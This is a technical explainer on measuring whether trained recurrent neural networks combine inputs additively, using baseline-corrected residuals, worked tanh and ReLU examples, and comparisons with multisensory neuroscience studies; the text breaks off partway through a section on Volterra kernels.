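# Testing whether trained recurrent networks respond to combined inputs non-additively

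## Recurrent networks and the superposition principle

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one step at a time. Its internal state at each step depends on both the current input and its previous state, which gives the network a memory. Neuroscientists train recurrent networks on tasks like those they give animals and compare the resulting dynamics with recorded brain activity. Engineers use these networks to model long sequences.

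A system is linear when it obeys the superposition principle, meaning that its response to a weighted sum of inputs is the same weighted sum of its responses to the separate inputs. For example, a stiff beam under two small loads bends by the sum of the two separate deflections. If a trained recurrent network behaves this way, its responses to separate inputs determine its response to every combination of them, and a single matrix could replace the whole network. Otherwise, the network computes something about the combination that no sum of separate responses can provide, such as whether two signals agree. Most recurrent networks consist of nonlinear units, which make non-additive responses possible but do not guarantee them.

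### The recurrent update and what training changes

A standard recurrent network follows two equations:

h(t+1) = φ(W h(t) + B x(t) + c)

y(t) = V h(t)

Here x(t) is the input at step t, and h(t) is the hidden state, the vector of the recurrent units' activities. The matrix B carries the input to the units, W carries each unit's activity to the others, and c is a bias, a constant added to each unit's input. The activation function φ acts on each unit separately. Common choices are tanh, which flattens out for strong input, and the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(z, 0), which passes positive values and sets negative ones to zero. The readout V turns the hidden state into an output.

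The form of the recurrent update varies between papers, which matters for any test of additivity. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (2026) allows any arithmetic function of the previous state and the current input, with the bias-free ReLU network as one case. Ghosh and Butler (2026), in *Normative and neural network models of multisensory integration*, pass the readout through another function, such as the softmax that turns scores into choice probabilities. Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs Under Memory Demands*, apply φ only to the previous state, so a new input enters linearly and passes through the nonlinearity one step later. Two inputs that arrive together at a resting network of this kind always produce an additive state at the first step, though later states may not be additive, whereas in the standard form additivity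 can already fail at the first step.

Training changes W, B, V and c but not φ. The usual method, backpropagation through time, runs the network over a sequence, compares the output with a target, and traces the error back through the steps to find how much each weight contributed. Because the same W acts at every step, changing it alters the effect of inputs at many delays. Proca, Dominé and colleagues (2025), in *Learning dynamics in linear recurrent neural networks*, worked out what training does when φ is linear. They assumed uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and weights already aligned with the structure of the task. Under these assumptions, the network splits into independent channels. Each channel multiplies an input that arrived k steps before the last one by bᵏ, where b is the channel's recurrent weight, and by a constant set by the input and output weights. Training fits the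 constant to the overall scale of the task and b to the way an input's importance changes with age. If the task is to add up all inputs equally, b goes to 1; if each step back in time should multiply an input's influence by λ, b goes to λ. Training a linear network can therefore change how much each input counts, but the output remains a weighted sum of the inputs.

### Unrolling the linear case

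To see why, let φ be the identity, set the bias to zero and start from h(0) = 0. The first few states are:

h(1) = B x(0)

h(2) = W B x(0) + B x(1)

h(3) = W² B x(0) + W B x(1) + B x(2)

and in general

h(t) = Σ Wᵗ⁻¹⁻ⁱ B x(i), summed over i from 0 to t−1.

Each past input contributes one term, which is the input multiplied by a matrix that depends only on how long ago the input arrived. No term contains a product of two inputs.

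If the input is the sum of two sequences, a(i) + b(i), every term splits in two, and the state is the sum of the states that a and b would each have produced alone. This is additivity. Multiplying the whole input sequence by a number α multiplies every term by α, which is scaling, or homogeneity. Since y is V times h, the output also has both properties. MIT's *Systems* (2026), a lecture in signal processing, defines a linear system as one that has both, and Boyd and Lall, in *Linear functions*, call the pair "superposition". They add that every linear function is multiplication by a unique matrix. An experimenter can therefore obtain a complete description of a linear recurrent network by sending a single unit pulse into each input channel and recording the output at every later step.

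The inputs in this argument are whole sequences. Two patterns form a sum whether they overlap in time or follow each other, since patterns that follow each other can each be padded with zeros where the other is active. The principle therefore covers memory as well as simultaneous inputs, and in an additive network an earlier input cannot change how the network processes a later one.

A system can satisfy scaling without being additive. An MIT exercise describes a system that copies its input if the first two samples differ and otherwise gives zero. Doubling the input leaves the samples different, so scaling holds. Yet the sequences (1, 0) and (0, 1) each pass through unchanged, while their sum (1, 1) gives zero. Recurrent networks offer a less contrived case. In a ReLU network without biases that starts from zero, doubling the input doubles every state at every step, because max(2z, 0) =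 2 max(z, 0). The network can still be far from additive. For example, a single ReLU unit gives 1 for an input of 1 and 0 for an input of −1, but 0 for their sum. An experimenter who varied only the input strength would wrongly conclude that such a network is linear. Additivity is the property to test, because a continuous network that is additive must also satisfy scaling. Additivity implies scaling by whole numbers and fractions, and continuity extends this to every real number.

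### Why a baseline must come off

Put the bias back, keep φ linear, and allow any starting state. Unrolling now gives

h(t) = Wᵗ h(0) + Σ Wʲ c + Σ Wᵗ⁻¹⁻ⁱ B x(i),

with j and i both running from 0 to t−1. The terms in h(0) and c do not depend on the input. Together they make up R(0), the response to no input. A system of this kind, a linear part plus a constant, is affine, and it fails the superposition principle as it stands. The textbook case is y = x + 1: inputs of 2 and 5 give 3 and 6, which add to 9, but an input of 7 gives 8. Adding the separate responses counts the constant twice, whereas the combined response contains it once. Subtracting the response to no input from each of the three restores additivity.

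In a recurrent network, the baseline changes from step to step. For example, a linear unit with h(t+1) = 0.5 h(t) + x(t) + 1 that starts from zero and receives no input passes through 1, 1.5 and 1.75 on its way to 2. A pulse of 4 at step 0 leaves it at 2.75 after three steps, and so does a pulse of 2 at step 1. Both pulses together leave it at 3.75, not at 5.5, the sum of the two separate values. Subtracting the three-step baseline of 1.75 from each value gives separate effects of 1 and 1 and a joint effect of 2, so the effects add. Subtracting the resting value of 2 instead would create a spurious discrepancy, so the baseline must come from the same step and the same starting state.

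Ignoring the baseline can affect published measures too. Ghosh and Butler describe the additive model that Meredith and Stein applied in 1986 to neurons in the cat's superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that receives both visual and auditory input. The model predicts that a neuron's firing rate to a combined stimulus will equal its auditory rate plus its visual rate, and any deviation is given as a percentage. It has no term for spontaneous firing. Suppose a neuron fires at 5 spikes per second in silence and darkness, at 15 to a sound and at 25 to a light. If it adds the two effects perfectly, it will fire at 35 to both together. The model predicts 40, so the neuron counts as sub-additive by 12.5 per cent.

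Subtracting the baseline removes only a constant. In a nonlinear network, the bias also determines which part of φ each unit operates on, and therefore how strongly the unit responds to a given input, and no baseline correction can undo this effect.

### The hypothesis under test

Let p₁ and p₂ be two input patterns on which the network has trained, and let R stand for its response. The hypothesis is that, for weights α and β in some stated range,

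R(αp₁ + βp₂) − R(0) = α[R(p₁) − R(0)] + β[R(p₂) − R(0)].

With α = β = 1, any failure of superposition appears as a non-zero residual D = R(p₁+p₂) − R(p₁) − R(p₂) + R(0). The baseline enters the expanded equation only as (1 − α − β)R(0), which is zero for a half-and-half blend of two patterns. A plain sum leaves −R(0), so a test that uses sums can go wrong if it omits the baseline correction.

Success on p₁ and p₂ separately is no evidence for the hypothesis. Training on the two patterns constrains R at two points. If the network is affine, those two responses and the baseline determine its response to every mixture. Otherwise, a mixture is a new input, and the network's response to it depends on the particular weights that training produced.

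### Nonlinear units, non-additive responses and demanding tasks

Discussions of "nonlinear" recurrent networks often run together three questions that call for different evidence.

*Are the units nonlinear?* This is a fact about φ, and reading the network's code settles it.

Only measurement or analysis of the trained weights can show whether a network responds non-additively to the inputs it receives, and the answer depends on those inputs. A tanh unit gives 0.0997 for an input of 0.1 and 0.1974 for an input of 0.2, which is within about 1 per cent of double. For inputs of 1 and 2 it gives 0.762 and 0.964, which is 37 per cent short of double. The general reason is linearisation. Boyd and Lall explain that small deviations around any point where a function is differentiable are approximately related by a linear function. ReLU units can be exactly additive. For example, a unit with a bias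 of 5 stays on the linear part of its function if its total input before the bias never falls below −5.

Whether a task needs non-additivity depends on the best score any additive system could reach, which one can often work out without training a network. Ghosh and Butler describe a family of multisensory tasks, introduced by Ghosh and collaborators in 2024, that allow a direct comparison of additive and non-additive strategies. In the most extreme version, an observer who scores significantly above chance must be using a non-additive strategy.

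A network that solves a task that is impossible for any additive system must respond non-additively, and must therefore contain a nonlinearity somewhere. But a nonlinearity does not guarantee a non-additive response, and a non-additive response does not guarantee that the network can solve such a task. Real neurons, for example, are nonlinear, but when Coen and colleagues trained mice in 2023 to locate a source using sights and sounds, a fairly simple additive model accounted well for both the behaviour and the neural activity. Ghosh and Butler report limited evidence that interaction terms improved on that model.

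The delay task that Sharma and colleagues studied shows that nonlinearity can help a network even when the target is additive. The network must reproduce its input k steps late, which a linear network with enough units can do, but most of their networks had two units. When inputs were rare, networks with ReLU recurrence used the rectification to erase an input as soon as it stopped mattering, whereas a linear recurrence could only let it fade. The nonlinearity was useful because the network was small. The third question therefore needs a qualification, because a task may require non-additivity from every system or only from systems below a certain size.

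### Units, hidden state and output

R can stand for the activity of one unit, the whole hidden state, or the output, and a network can pass the test at one of these levels but fail it at another.

The hidden state is additive exactly when every unit in it is. With a linear readout, an additive hidden state produces an additive output, because the output's residual is V times the hidden state's residual. But an additive output doesn't imply additive units. For example, if one ReLU unit receives z and another receives −z, with readout weights of 1 and −1, the output is max(z, 0) − max(−z, 0), which equals z for every z. The output satisfies the superposition principle even though neither unit does. More generally, any residual in a direction that V ignores has no effect on the output. A survey of single units can therefore find many sub-additive and supra-additive cells (very few of the cat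 neurons matched the additive prediction exactly) without showing how the circuit as a whole combines its inputs.

A nonlinear readout creates the opposite mismatch. Sharma and colleagues also trained networks with linear recurrence and a ReLU on the output, so the hidden state is additive by construction but the output need not be. For example, if one stored input contributes −2 to the readout and another contributes +1, they give outputs of 0 and 1 alone but max(−1, 0) = 0 together. Softmax readouts raise a similar difficulty, since probabilities cannot exceed 1 however strongly two inputs favour the same choice. For a network that makes choices, it is usually better to test additivity on the scores that enter the softmax.

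### Feature superposition is a different idea

In research on the interpretability of neural networks, "superposition" has a different meaning. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the name to networks that represent more features than they have dimensions, so that some features must have overlapping directions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, add the condition that a decoder can still recover each feature to a stated accuracy. The two meanings are easiest to confuse in the "temporal superposition" of Sharma and colleagues, because it concerns recurrent networks and starts from the same unrolled sum as above. An input s steps old lies along the direction Wˢ B, so each input occupies a succession of directions as it ages, and a long enough memory needs more directions than the network has units. This crowding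 occurs even in a linear recurrence, where the hidden state obeys the superposition principle exactly. Additivity even causes one of the resulting errors, which Sharma and colleagues call composition interference, where the directions of two inputs add up to nearly the direction of a third and the state looks as if that third input had arrived. Nonlinearity matters when the features are decoded. In an example from Shi and colleagues, two features share one dimension, and as they become rarer a ReLU decoder recovers both almost perfectly, while any linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. Evidence that a network stores features in superposition therefore doesn't show whether its response to two inputs equals the sum of its responses to each.

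## Comparing the response to two inputs with the sum of separate responses

The direct way to test a trained network for additivity is to run it four times: with no input, with pattern a, with pattern b, and with both. Patterns a and b are whole input sequences, which may overlap or follow one another.

The residual D = R(a+b) − R(a) − R(b) + R(0) equals [R(a+b) − R(b)] − [R(a) − R(0)], which is the effect of adding a when b is present minus its effect when b is absent. *How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) uses the same difference to find interacting features in text and image classifiers, treating the four runs as the corners of a rectangle. If D is zero, a plane passes through all four responses. Otherwise the two inputs interact, and the size of D measures how far the responses depart from a plane.

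### Running the test

1. Fix the starting state. Give h(0) the same value in all four runs, either zero or the state in which the network waits for a trial.
2. Record R(0), R(a), R(b) and R(a+b) at every time step, for the hidden state as well as the output.
3. Compute D step by step. It should be zero until the later input begins, because up to then the network has received the same thing with and without that input. Any other value means a mistake in the code.
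4. Divide the size of D by the size of R(a+b) − R(0), using the root mean square over time steps and units for both.
5. Repeat with other pairs, amplitudes and delays.

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Analog Resonant Recurrent Neural Networks via Metacircuits*, ran this kind of test on a trained recurrent network, a simulated 7-by-7 grid of coupled resonators whose equations of motion become a recurrent update when time advances in steps. The grid receives three successive bursts of vibration, each at 40 Hz for a 0 or 60 Hz for a 1, and has to indicate whether the number of 1s is odd. For every test waveform, they simulated the response to the first two bursts alone, to the third alone, and to all three. An undriven grid stays at rest, so R(0) is zero. During the third burst, the residual was 55.6 per cent of the combined response. When they made the grid linear by removing the cubic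 term from the springs, the residual vanished and accuracy fell from 100 to 62.5 per cent. The vibration left over from the earlier bursts was about equally strong with and without the cubic term. Memory alone therefore cannot explain the residual, which came from the interaction between the stored state and the new input.

Anything that the network receives on every trial, such as a cue to respond, belongs in all four runs, including the baseline. If people press a button on every trial of an experiment that records brain activity, the sum of the auditory and visual responses contains two button presses, but the combined response contains only one. *Multisensory signalling enhances pupil dilation* describes this as a standard criticism of the additive model, and avoids the problem by measuring pupils while nobody made an overt response. A tutorial by Stevenson, Ghose and colleagues (2014),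 *Identifying and Quantifying Multisensory Integration*, describes another remedy, which is to present every stimulus at a high and a low strength and compare the changes, so that shared activity cancels. This requires more trials and shrinks the effect. It is rarely necessary for a simulated network, because one more run supplies the right baseline.

When inputs arrive at different times, the separate responses must line up in time with the combined one before they are added. *Being First Matters*, a study of brain potentials evoked by sounds and flashes, did this for 13 combinations of order and delay. For each, it shifted the two single-stimulus recordings until their onsets were as far apart as in the real pair, added them, and baseline-corrected the sum in the same way as the real recording. Shifting is valid only if the system responds to an input in the same way whenever it arrives.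 A network that is still settling from its starting state does not, so it is safer to run b alone at the time it arrives in the combined run.

Testing two inputs at only one relative delay can miss an interaction between them. In *Projection-specific integration of convergent thalamic and retrosplenial signals in the presubicular head*, Richevaux, Lim and colleagues (2025) used light to activate two pathways that converge on single neurons in the mouse's head-direction system. They varied the delay from −50 to +50 milliseconds, and the neurons fired only when it was between −2 and +5 milliseconds. An experimenter who tested only a 20-millisecond delay would have concluded that the two pathways do not cooperate.

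### Worked examples

The table shows the test applied to systems small enough to check by hand. Responses are rounded to three decimal places, but each D is calculated from the unrounded values.

| System | Inputs | R(0) | R(a) | R(b) | R(a+b) | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh(x) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.462 | 0.462 | 0.762 | −0.163 |
| Two-step tanh recurrence | 0.5 at step 1, 0.5 at step 2 | 0 | 0.393 | 0.462 | 0.724 | −0.132 |
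| x + 0.3 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0 |
| tanh(x) | 0.5 and −0.5 | 0 | 0.462 | −0.462 | 0 | 0 |
| tanh(x + 0.5) | 0.5 and −0.5 | 0.462 | 0.762 | 0 | 0.462 | +0.163 |
| ReLU(x) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| ReLU(x) | 1 and −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

For a single tanh unit with two inputs of 0.5, the separate responses add up to 0.924, but the combined response is only 0.762. The residual, the combined response minus the sum, is −0.163, which is 21 per cent of the combined response in magnitude. The unit saturates, so the second input adds less to the response than it would alone.

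The recurrent example has one unit with h₁ = tanh(x₁) and h₂ = tanh(0.9h₁ + x₂). The first pulse alone leaves the unit at 0.462 after one step and 0.393 after two. The second pulse alone gives 0.462 at step 2. Both pulses together give 0.724, so D = 0.724 − 0.393 − 0.462 = −0.132, a difference equal to 18 per cent of the combined response. Although the pulses never overlap in time, they interact because the unit still holds a trace of the first when the second arrives.

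If the same unit keeps running without further input, D is −0.161 at step 3, −0.163 at step 4 and −0.155 at step 5. The combined response fades over these steps, so the normalised residual rises from 18 per cent at step 2 to 39 per cent at step 5. Whole time courses are recorded because a measurement at step 2 alone would miss this rise.

For the linear unit y = x + 0.3 and two inputs of 0.5, leaving out the baseline R(0) gives a false residual of 1.3 − 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.3. Every pair of inputs gives the same −0.3, however small the inputs are. A residual that stays constant as the inputs shrink to zero is a sign that R(0) was left out.

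### How the residual grows with the input

For small inputs, the first two terms of the series for tanh are enough: tanh(z) ≈ z − z³/3. The linear terms cancel in D, which leaves

D ≈ −⅓[(a+b)³ − a³ − b³] = −⅓(3a²b + 3ab²) = −ab(a+b).

With a = b = 0.1, the formula gives −0.00200, and the exact value is −0.00196. With a = b = 0.5, the formula is much less accurate, giving −0.25 instead of −0.163, because the higher-order terms are no longer negligible.

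Doubling both inputs multiplies this D by eight but only about doubles the response, so the normalised residual grows fourfold. Nearly any tanh network therefore passes the additivity test if the inputs are weak enough, and a claim of additivity means little unless it states the input amplitude. The formula also applies to pulses at different times if a is the trace left by the first pulse, which is 0.9h₁ in the recurrent example. D then shrinks as the trace fades.

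A bias changes how D grows with the inputs. If the unit computes φ(x + c), then for small inputs D ≈ φ″(c)ab, where φ″ is the second derivative of the activation function. For tanh, φ″ is zero at c = 0, so the weaker cubic term dominates. At c = 0.5, φ″ is about −0.73, and two inputs of 0.1 give D = −0.0076, almost four times the residual of the unbiased unit. For any smooth response, the coefficient of ab is the mixed second derivative that Tsang and colleagues describe. Random input sequences can be used to estimate it for all pairs of delays at once, as a second-order kernel. In a ReLU network without biases, D doubles when both inputs double, so the normalised residual is the same at every amplitude and weakening the inputs does not bring the response closer to additive.

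On logarithmic axes, the slope of D against amplitude distinguishes three kinds of network. It is 1 for a bias-free ReLU network that starts from zero, about 2 for a network of smooth units with biases, and about 3 for a network of tanh units without biases.

### Pairs that hide a nonlinearity

The small-input formula gives D = 0 when b = −a, and this result is exact. The inputs sum to zero, and the separate responses cancel because tanh(−a) = −tanh(a). The same holds for an entire tanh network that has no biases and starts from zero, because reversing the sign of its input reverses the sign of every state. Such a network can be strongly nonlinear and still give D = 0 for every pattern paired with its negative. A bias of 0.5 breaks the symmetry, and the inputs 0.5 and −0.5 then give D = +0.163.

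For a ReLU unit, opposite inputs reveal the nonlinearity but inputs of the same sign do not. Inputs of 1 and −1 give D = −1. Inputs of 1 and 2 both fall on the straight part of the function and give D = 0, so they miss the nonlinearity just as a scaling test does. Since one type of unit appears additive for opposite inputs and the other for inputs of the same sign, a set of test pairs should include both kinds.

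Inputs that enter through separate channels can also conceal a nonlinearity. Suppose the output is tanh(x₁) + tanh(x₂). If a uses only the first channel and b only the second, D is exactly zero at any amplitude, because neither input changes the other's effect. Yet two pulses of 0.5 in the first channel give D = −0.163. Tsang and colleagues define two features as interacting if no sum of two functions, each omitting one of the features, can reproduce the response. These functions may be nonlinear. A zero residual for a sound and a light therefore shows that the network adds their effects, but not that it responds linearly to either. Testing the full superposition principle also requires pairs of inputs within each channel.

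With long delays, D shrinks because the first input's effect on the network fades. If nothing of a remains when b arrives, then R(a) equals R(0) and R(a+b) equals R(b), so D is zero in any network. The size of R(a) − R(0) at the moment b arrives should therefore be reported with every D measured after a delay. Zhou and colleagues did this by reporting how much vibration remained after the first two bursts.

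### Noise floors and control networks

In a simulation without noise, D from an additive network should be zero up to rounding error, which is around one ten-millionth of the response in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. But many networks used in neuroscience include random noise in their units. If the noise is independent in the four runs and has a standard deviation of σ in each, D has a standard deviation of 2σ. With σ = 0.1, averaging 100 repeats of each run reduces this to 0.02, so a D of 0.01 would not be evidence of non-additivity. It is better to use the same random numbers in all four runs. Two of the runs are added in D and two are subtracted, so the noise cancels exactly in a linear network.

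Zhou and colleagues cut each noisy waveform into an early and a late part instead of generating new noise for each part, so the two parts added up exactly to the original waveform.

Noise also biases the normalised residual upwards, because a root mean square is never negative. An additive network with noisy units will have a residual above zero, however many pairs the experimenter averages. To find the residual that noise alone produces, the experimenter can take four independent batches of runs under the same condition and put them through the calculation as if they were R(0), R(a), R(b) and R(a+b).

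Another check is whether the residual repeats across trials. *A separable neural code in monkey IT enables perfect CAPTCHA decoding* (Katti and Arun, 2022) compared the responses of monkey neurons to letter strings with their responses to single letters. It measured each neuron's reliability by correlating its responses on odd-numbered and even-numbered repetitions, and used this split-half correlation as the upper limit on a model's expected performance. The limit is approximate, and some models exceeded it because a fit with few parameters averages out noise that remains in the raw data. The same check can be applied to D by computing it separately from odd and even trials. A genuine residual will have the same pattern over time and units in both halves.

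Testing many pairs produces false positives. Twenty patterns form 190 pairs, which take 211 runs because the response to each single pattern is reused across many pairs. If the network is additive and 5 per cent of null results pass the threshold, nine or ten pairs will appear to interact. *DeepROCK* (2023) addresses this problem for deep networks in general. Earlier methods rank candidate interactions by strength, whereas it aims to select a set of interactions with a controlled error rate.

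Two control networks help with interpretation. The first is a linear copy, which keeps the trained weights but replaces φ with the identity. Its D must be at the noise floor. If it is not, the experimenter has probably left out the baseline, misaligned the time steps, or overlooked a step that clips or rescales the input. Zhou and colleagues got the same check by removing the cubic term. A linear copy can be unstable because the identity, unlike tanh, does not keep activity bounded, so the experimenter may need to keep the runs short or scale down W.

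The second control is the same network before training. Nonlinear units driven hard enough give a non-zero D even with random weights, so this comparison is needed to show how much training added or removed. It is fair only if both networks respond with about the same strength, because a weakly driven untrained network will look additive for reasons unrelated to training. In the resonator grid, training adjusted only the linear stiffness of the springs, while the cubic coefficient was fixed from the start. The 55.6 per cent residual shows that the trained grid mixes its inputs, but the same figure for an untrained grid is needed to show that it learned to do so.

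### Residuals that come from the output or the input range

In the resonator network, a residual can come from the readout alone, because the readout squares each probe's displacement. In the linear version, if one burst moves a probe by 1 and another moves it by 2, both together move it by 3, so D is 0 for the state. The corresponding outputs are 1, 4 and 9, so D for the output is 9 − (1 + 4) = 4.

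When outputs are probabilities, D can also be nonzero even though the inputs don't interact. Ghosh and Butler describe the race model, in which each sense reaches a decision independently and the faster one determines the response. The probability of having responded by a given time is then p + q − pq, where p and q are the probabilities for each sense alone. If both are 0.5, the combined probability is 0.75 and D is −0.25.

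A threshold can push the residual in the opposite direction. In the mouse neurons that Richevaux and colleagues studied, the first of a series of paired stimuli raised the voltage by 11.1 millivolts on average, compared with 7.7 for the calculated sum of the separate responses, a ratio of about 1.4. The firing threshold magnified this effect. In five cells, stimulating each pathway alone triggered spikes with probabilities of 0.008 and 0.024, while stimulating both together did so with a probability of 0.268, more than eight times the sum.

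The choice of analysis can decide whether a response appears additive. *Inverted encoding of neural responses to audiovisual stimuli reveals super-additive multisensory enhancement* reports that the average brain potentials of 41 people in response to a sound and a flash together did not differ significantly from the sum of their potentials in response to each alone. The super-additive effect in the title came from inverted encoding, which reconstructs a property of the stimulus from the pattern of activity. Reconstruction accuracy need not add up even when the signals do, so the two results are compatible. A report of non-additivity in a network should therefore state whether R is a voltage-like state, a score, a probability or an accuracy.

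The test can also mislead when the combined input is stronger than any input used in training. If a network was trained on inputs between 0 and 1, for example, a = b = 1 gives a sum of 2. A tanh unit then has a residual of −0.559, or 58 per cent of the combined response. That figure is correct, but it describes the unit's response to an input that the task never produces. Repeating the test with a/2 and b/2 gives a useful comparison because their sum stays within the trained range. Here the residual falls to 21 per cent of the combined response, as in the first worked example.

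With consecutive inputs, the unfamiliar runs can be those that present each part alone. The resonator grid was trained on complete sequences of three bursts, so it had seen the combined input but never a sequence in which the first two bursts or the last were silent. A four-run test will nearly always include at least one run that is new to the network. D is still valid because it describes the trained weights, but whether the network handles an untrained combination correctly is a separate question about generalisation.

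### Regressions that mistake averaging for addition

Many studies fit the combined response as a weighted sum of the separate responses, instead of computing D, and call the system additive if the fit is good. This test is too lenient when the weights are free. For example, a unit that averages its inputs might respond with 10 to a, 20 to b and 15 to both. A regression with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 fits perfectly, but D, assuming no baseline activity, is 15 − 10 − 20 = −15, a deviation from additivity as large as the combined response.

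Katti and Arun recorded from the inferior temporal cortex, a region that monkeys and humans use to recognise objects. They modelled the response to a string of two to six letters as a weighted sum of the responses to its letters, with a separate weight for each position in each length of string. The weighted sum predicted responses better than a weighted product did, though both predictions were weak, with average correlations of 0.11 and 0.08 on held-out trials. Randomly reassigning the strings' responses destroyed the fit, so it was not an artefact of having 25 parameters. But the slope of the string responses against the unweighted sum of the letter responses fell as 1/n for strings of n letters, so the neurons were close to averaging their responses to the letters. Katti and Arun attribute this to divisive normalisation, in which each neuron's response is divided by the total activity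 of a population.

Averaging is non-additive because each letter's contribution depends on how many others are present. The regression did not detect this because its weights could be smaller for longer strings. Fixing every weight at 1, as D does, prevents the error. Requiring the same weights for single inputs, pairs and larger combinations is a weaker safeguard.

### The difference and the ratio

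Researchers who study multisensory neurons often use a ratio instead of a difference. *Nonlinear fusion is optimal for a wide class of multisensory tasks* (Ghosh, Béna and colleagues, 2024) defines additivity as R(a,b)/(R(a) + R(b)), where a and b arrive through different sensory channels. A ratio of 1 means the response is additive, below 1 sub-additive, and above 1 super-additive. When R(0) is zero, the ratio equals 1 + D/(R(a) + R(b)). For the tanh unit with two inputs of 0.5, the ratio is 0.824.

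The ratio has no units, so it is convenient for comparing neurons that fire at very different rates. It also allows simple cut-offs. Richevaux and colleagues counted a neuron as linear if its combined response was within 10 per cent of the calculated sum, and classified 7 of 11 neurons as supralinear, 3 as linear and 1 as sublinear. The 10 per cent cut-off is a convention rather than an estimate of the noise in each cell.

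The ratio has serious weaknesses for trained recurrent networks. It contains no baseline term, and it is undefined for a unit that responds only to the combination. Ghosh and colleagues had to mark such units separately, although they are the clearest cases of non-additivity and D handles them without difficulty. Units with tanh activation can also have negative responses. If a gives 0.5 and b gives −0.4, their sum is 0.1, and a combined response of 0.2 has a ratio of 2 because the denominator is small. The normalised residual also has a small denominator when R(a+b) is close to R(0), as with opposite inputs. Averaging the squared residuals and the squared responses over many pairs before dividing keeps the result stable.

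The ratio can also change with input strength when the difference, D, does not. If two weak inputs evoke 1 spike each and 6 together, the ratio is 3. If two strong inputs evoke 40 each and 84 together, the ratio is 1.05. D is 4 in both cases. Physiologists call the rise of the ratio at low input levels inverse effectiveness, and Ghosh and colleagues reproduced it in simulations of single spiking neurons. Sixty per cent of their simulated neurons changed state with input level, for example from super-additive for weak inputs to sub-additive for strong ones. Calling a neuron "super-additive" therefore usually describes its response at a particular input level.

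A third measure, the interactive index, compares the combined response with the stronger of the two separate responses. Stevenson and colleagues explain that a positive index can occur with a super-additive, additive or sub-additive response. For example, if a neuron's responses, minus its spontaneous activity, are 10 to a sound, 20 to a light and 30 to both, the index is 50 per cent and D is zero. The index shows whether adding a second input increases the response, not whether the effects add.

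None of these measures identifies a mechanism, as Ghosh and Butler point out for the super-additive and sub-additive labels. The simulated spiking neurons produced responses covering the whole range of labels without divisive normalisation, which other researchers had proposed as a mechanism for that range.

### All 31 combinations of five electrodes

Testing inputs in pairs may not be enough when a network receives several, because the residual for one pair can depend on the other inputs. The three-bit parity task is an extreme case. If an odd number of 1s scores +1, an even number scores −1, and the baseline for each bit is 0, then the residual for the first two bits is −4 when the third is 0 and +4 when it is 1. Averaging over the third bit would therefore show no interaction. Tsang and colleagues prevent such cancellation by squaring each residual before averaging. To limit computation,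 they check each pair in only two contexts, with all other features present and with all absent.

A full factorial design measures every combination of inputs. Parameshwaran and Bhalla (2012) used one in *Summation in the Hippocampal CA3-CA1 Network Remains Robustly Linear Following Inhibitory Modulation*. They placed five electrodes on a living slice of rat hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, to stimulate fibres that run from area CA3 to area CA1. Five electrodes can be on or off in 2⁵ = 32 ways. The researchers delivered all 31 patterns with at least one electrode on, three times each, and took the baseline from the half-second before each stimulus. These patterns were 5 single electrodes, 10 pairs, 10 triples, 5 sets of four and the complete set. They used a calcium-sensitive dye to measure the spiking of small groups of CA1 cells, averaging about four cells per group.

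Parameshwaran and Bhalla first fitted five weights for each cell group to all 31 responses, and a straight line described 91 per cent of the groups. Because the same weights had to fit single electrodes and every larger combination, this regression was less prone to the averaging error than one with new weights for each combination size. They then predicted each response from the measured responses to single electrodes. This stricter analysis gave a good linear fit in 78 per cent of groups, with an overall slope of 0.95. A slope so close to 1 is evidence against averaging, although the five single-electrode patterns lie on the line by construction.

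Responses also scaled roughly in proportion to the input. When the researchers cut the currents to 75 per cent, the responses fell to about 70 per cent, with a downward offset because some inputs no longer reached the firing threshold. When they blocked inhibition with a drug, 78 per cent of groups still summed linearly until strong inputs saturated the response.

The criterion for linearity was an R² above 0.75, where R² is 1 minus the squared error divided by the squared response. This threshold allows a root-mean-square error of up to half the response. The resonator network's 55.6 per cent residual corresponds to an R² of 0.69, just short of passing. The comparison understates how linear the hippocampal data are, because their error includes measurement noise from only three trials, while the simulated residual has no such noise. It still shows that a good linear fit can coexist with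 an interaction large enough to solve a task. There is no reason to accept such a loose threshold in a simulated network, where noise is under control.

Parameshwaran and Bhalla also warn that a group of neurons can respond linearly even if its individual neurons do not. In their single-cell recordings, the calcium signal was a step, with no response below a threshold and a fixed response above it. Steps can add up to a straight line if the thresholds differ. Suppose one cell fires when its input exceeds 0.5 and another when it exceeds 1.5. An input of 1 from either electrode alone triggers only the first cell, and both electrodes together trigger both cells. The group responds with 1, 1 and 2, which is additive, although D is −1 for the first cell and +1 for the second. This depends on the cells being different. In Parameshwaran and Bhalla's modelling, groups became non-linear when their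 cells received correlated input weights. They suggest that this, or a very small number of cells, explains why 22 per cent of the groups failed the test.

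## Measuring nonlinear processing with random input sequences

A long random sequence covers thousands of combinations of patterns, while the paired-input test covers one at a time, because each step of the sequence gives the network a new combination of recent inputs. The last 20 inputs form 190 pairs, and a run of 10,000 steps samples each pair at about 10,000 combinations of amplitudes. If the inputs are independent of one another, regression can separate each pair's contribution from the rest. However, regression gives statistical estimates, which contain errors, while the paired-input test uses exact subtraction.

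### The second-order Volterra kernel

A Volterra series writes a network's response as a polynomial in its past inputs, much as a Taylor series does for an ordinary function. For one input channel, the series to second order is

R(t) = k₀ + Σᵢ k₁(i) x(t−i) + Σᵢ Σⱼ k₂(i,j) x(t−i) x(t−j) + …

Here x(t−i) is the input i steps ago (lag i), and each sum runs over all lags. The constant k₀ is the response to no input. The first-order kernel k₁(i) gives the effect of a weak pulse i steps after it arrives. In a linear network, k₁(i) equals V Wⁱ⁻¹ B and all higher kernels are zero. The second-order kernel k₂(i,j) weights the product of the inputs at lags i and j, and by convention k₂(i,j) = k₂(j,i).

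Suppose that a pulse of size a arrives at lag i, a pulse of size b arrives at a different lag j, and kernels above the second order vanish. Then

R(a) = k₀ + k₁(i)a + k₂(i,i)a²

R(b) = k₀ + k₁(j)b + k₂(j,j)b²

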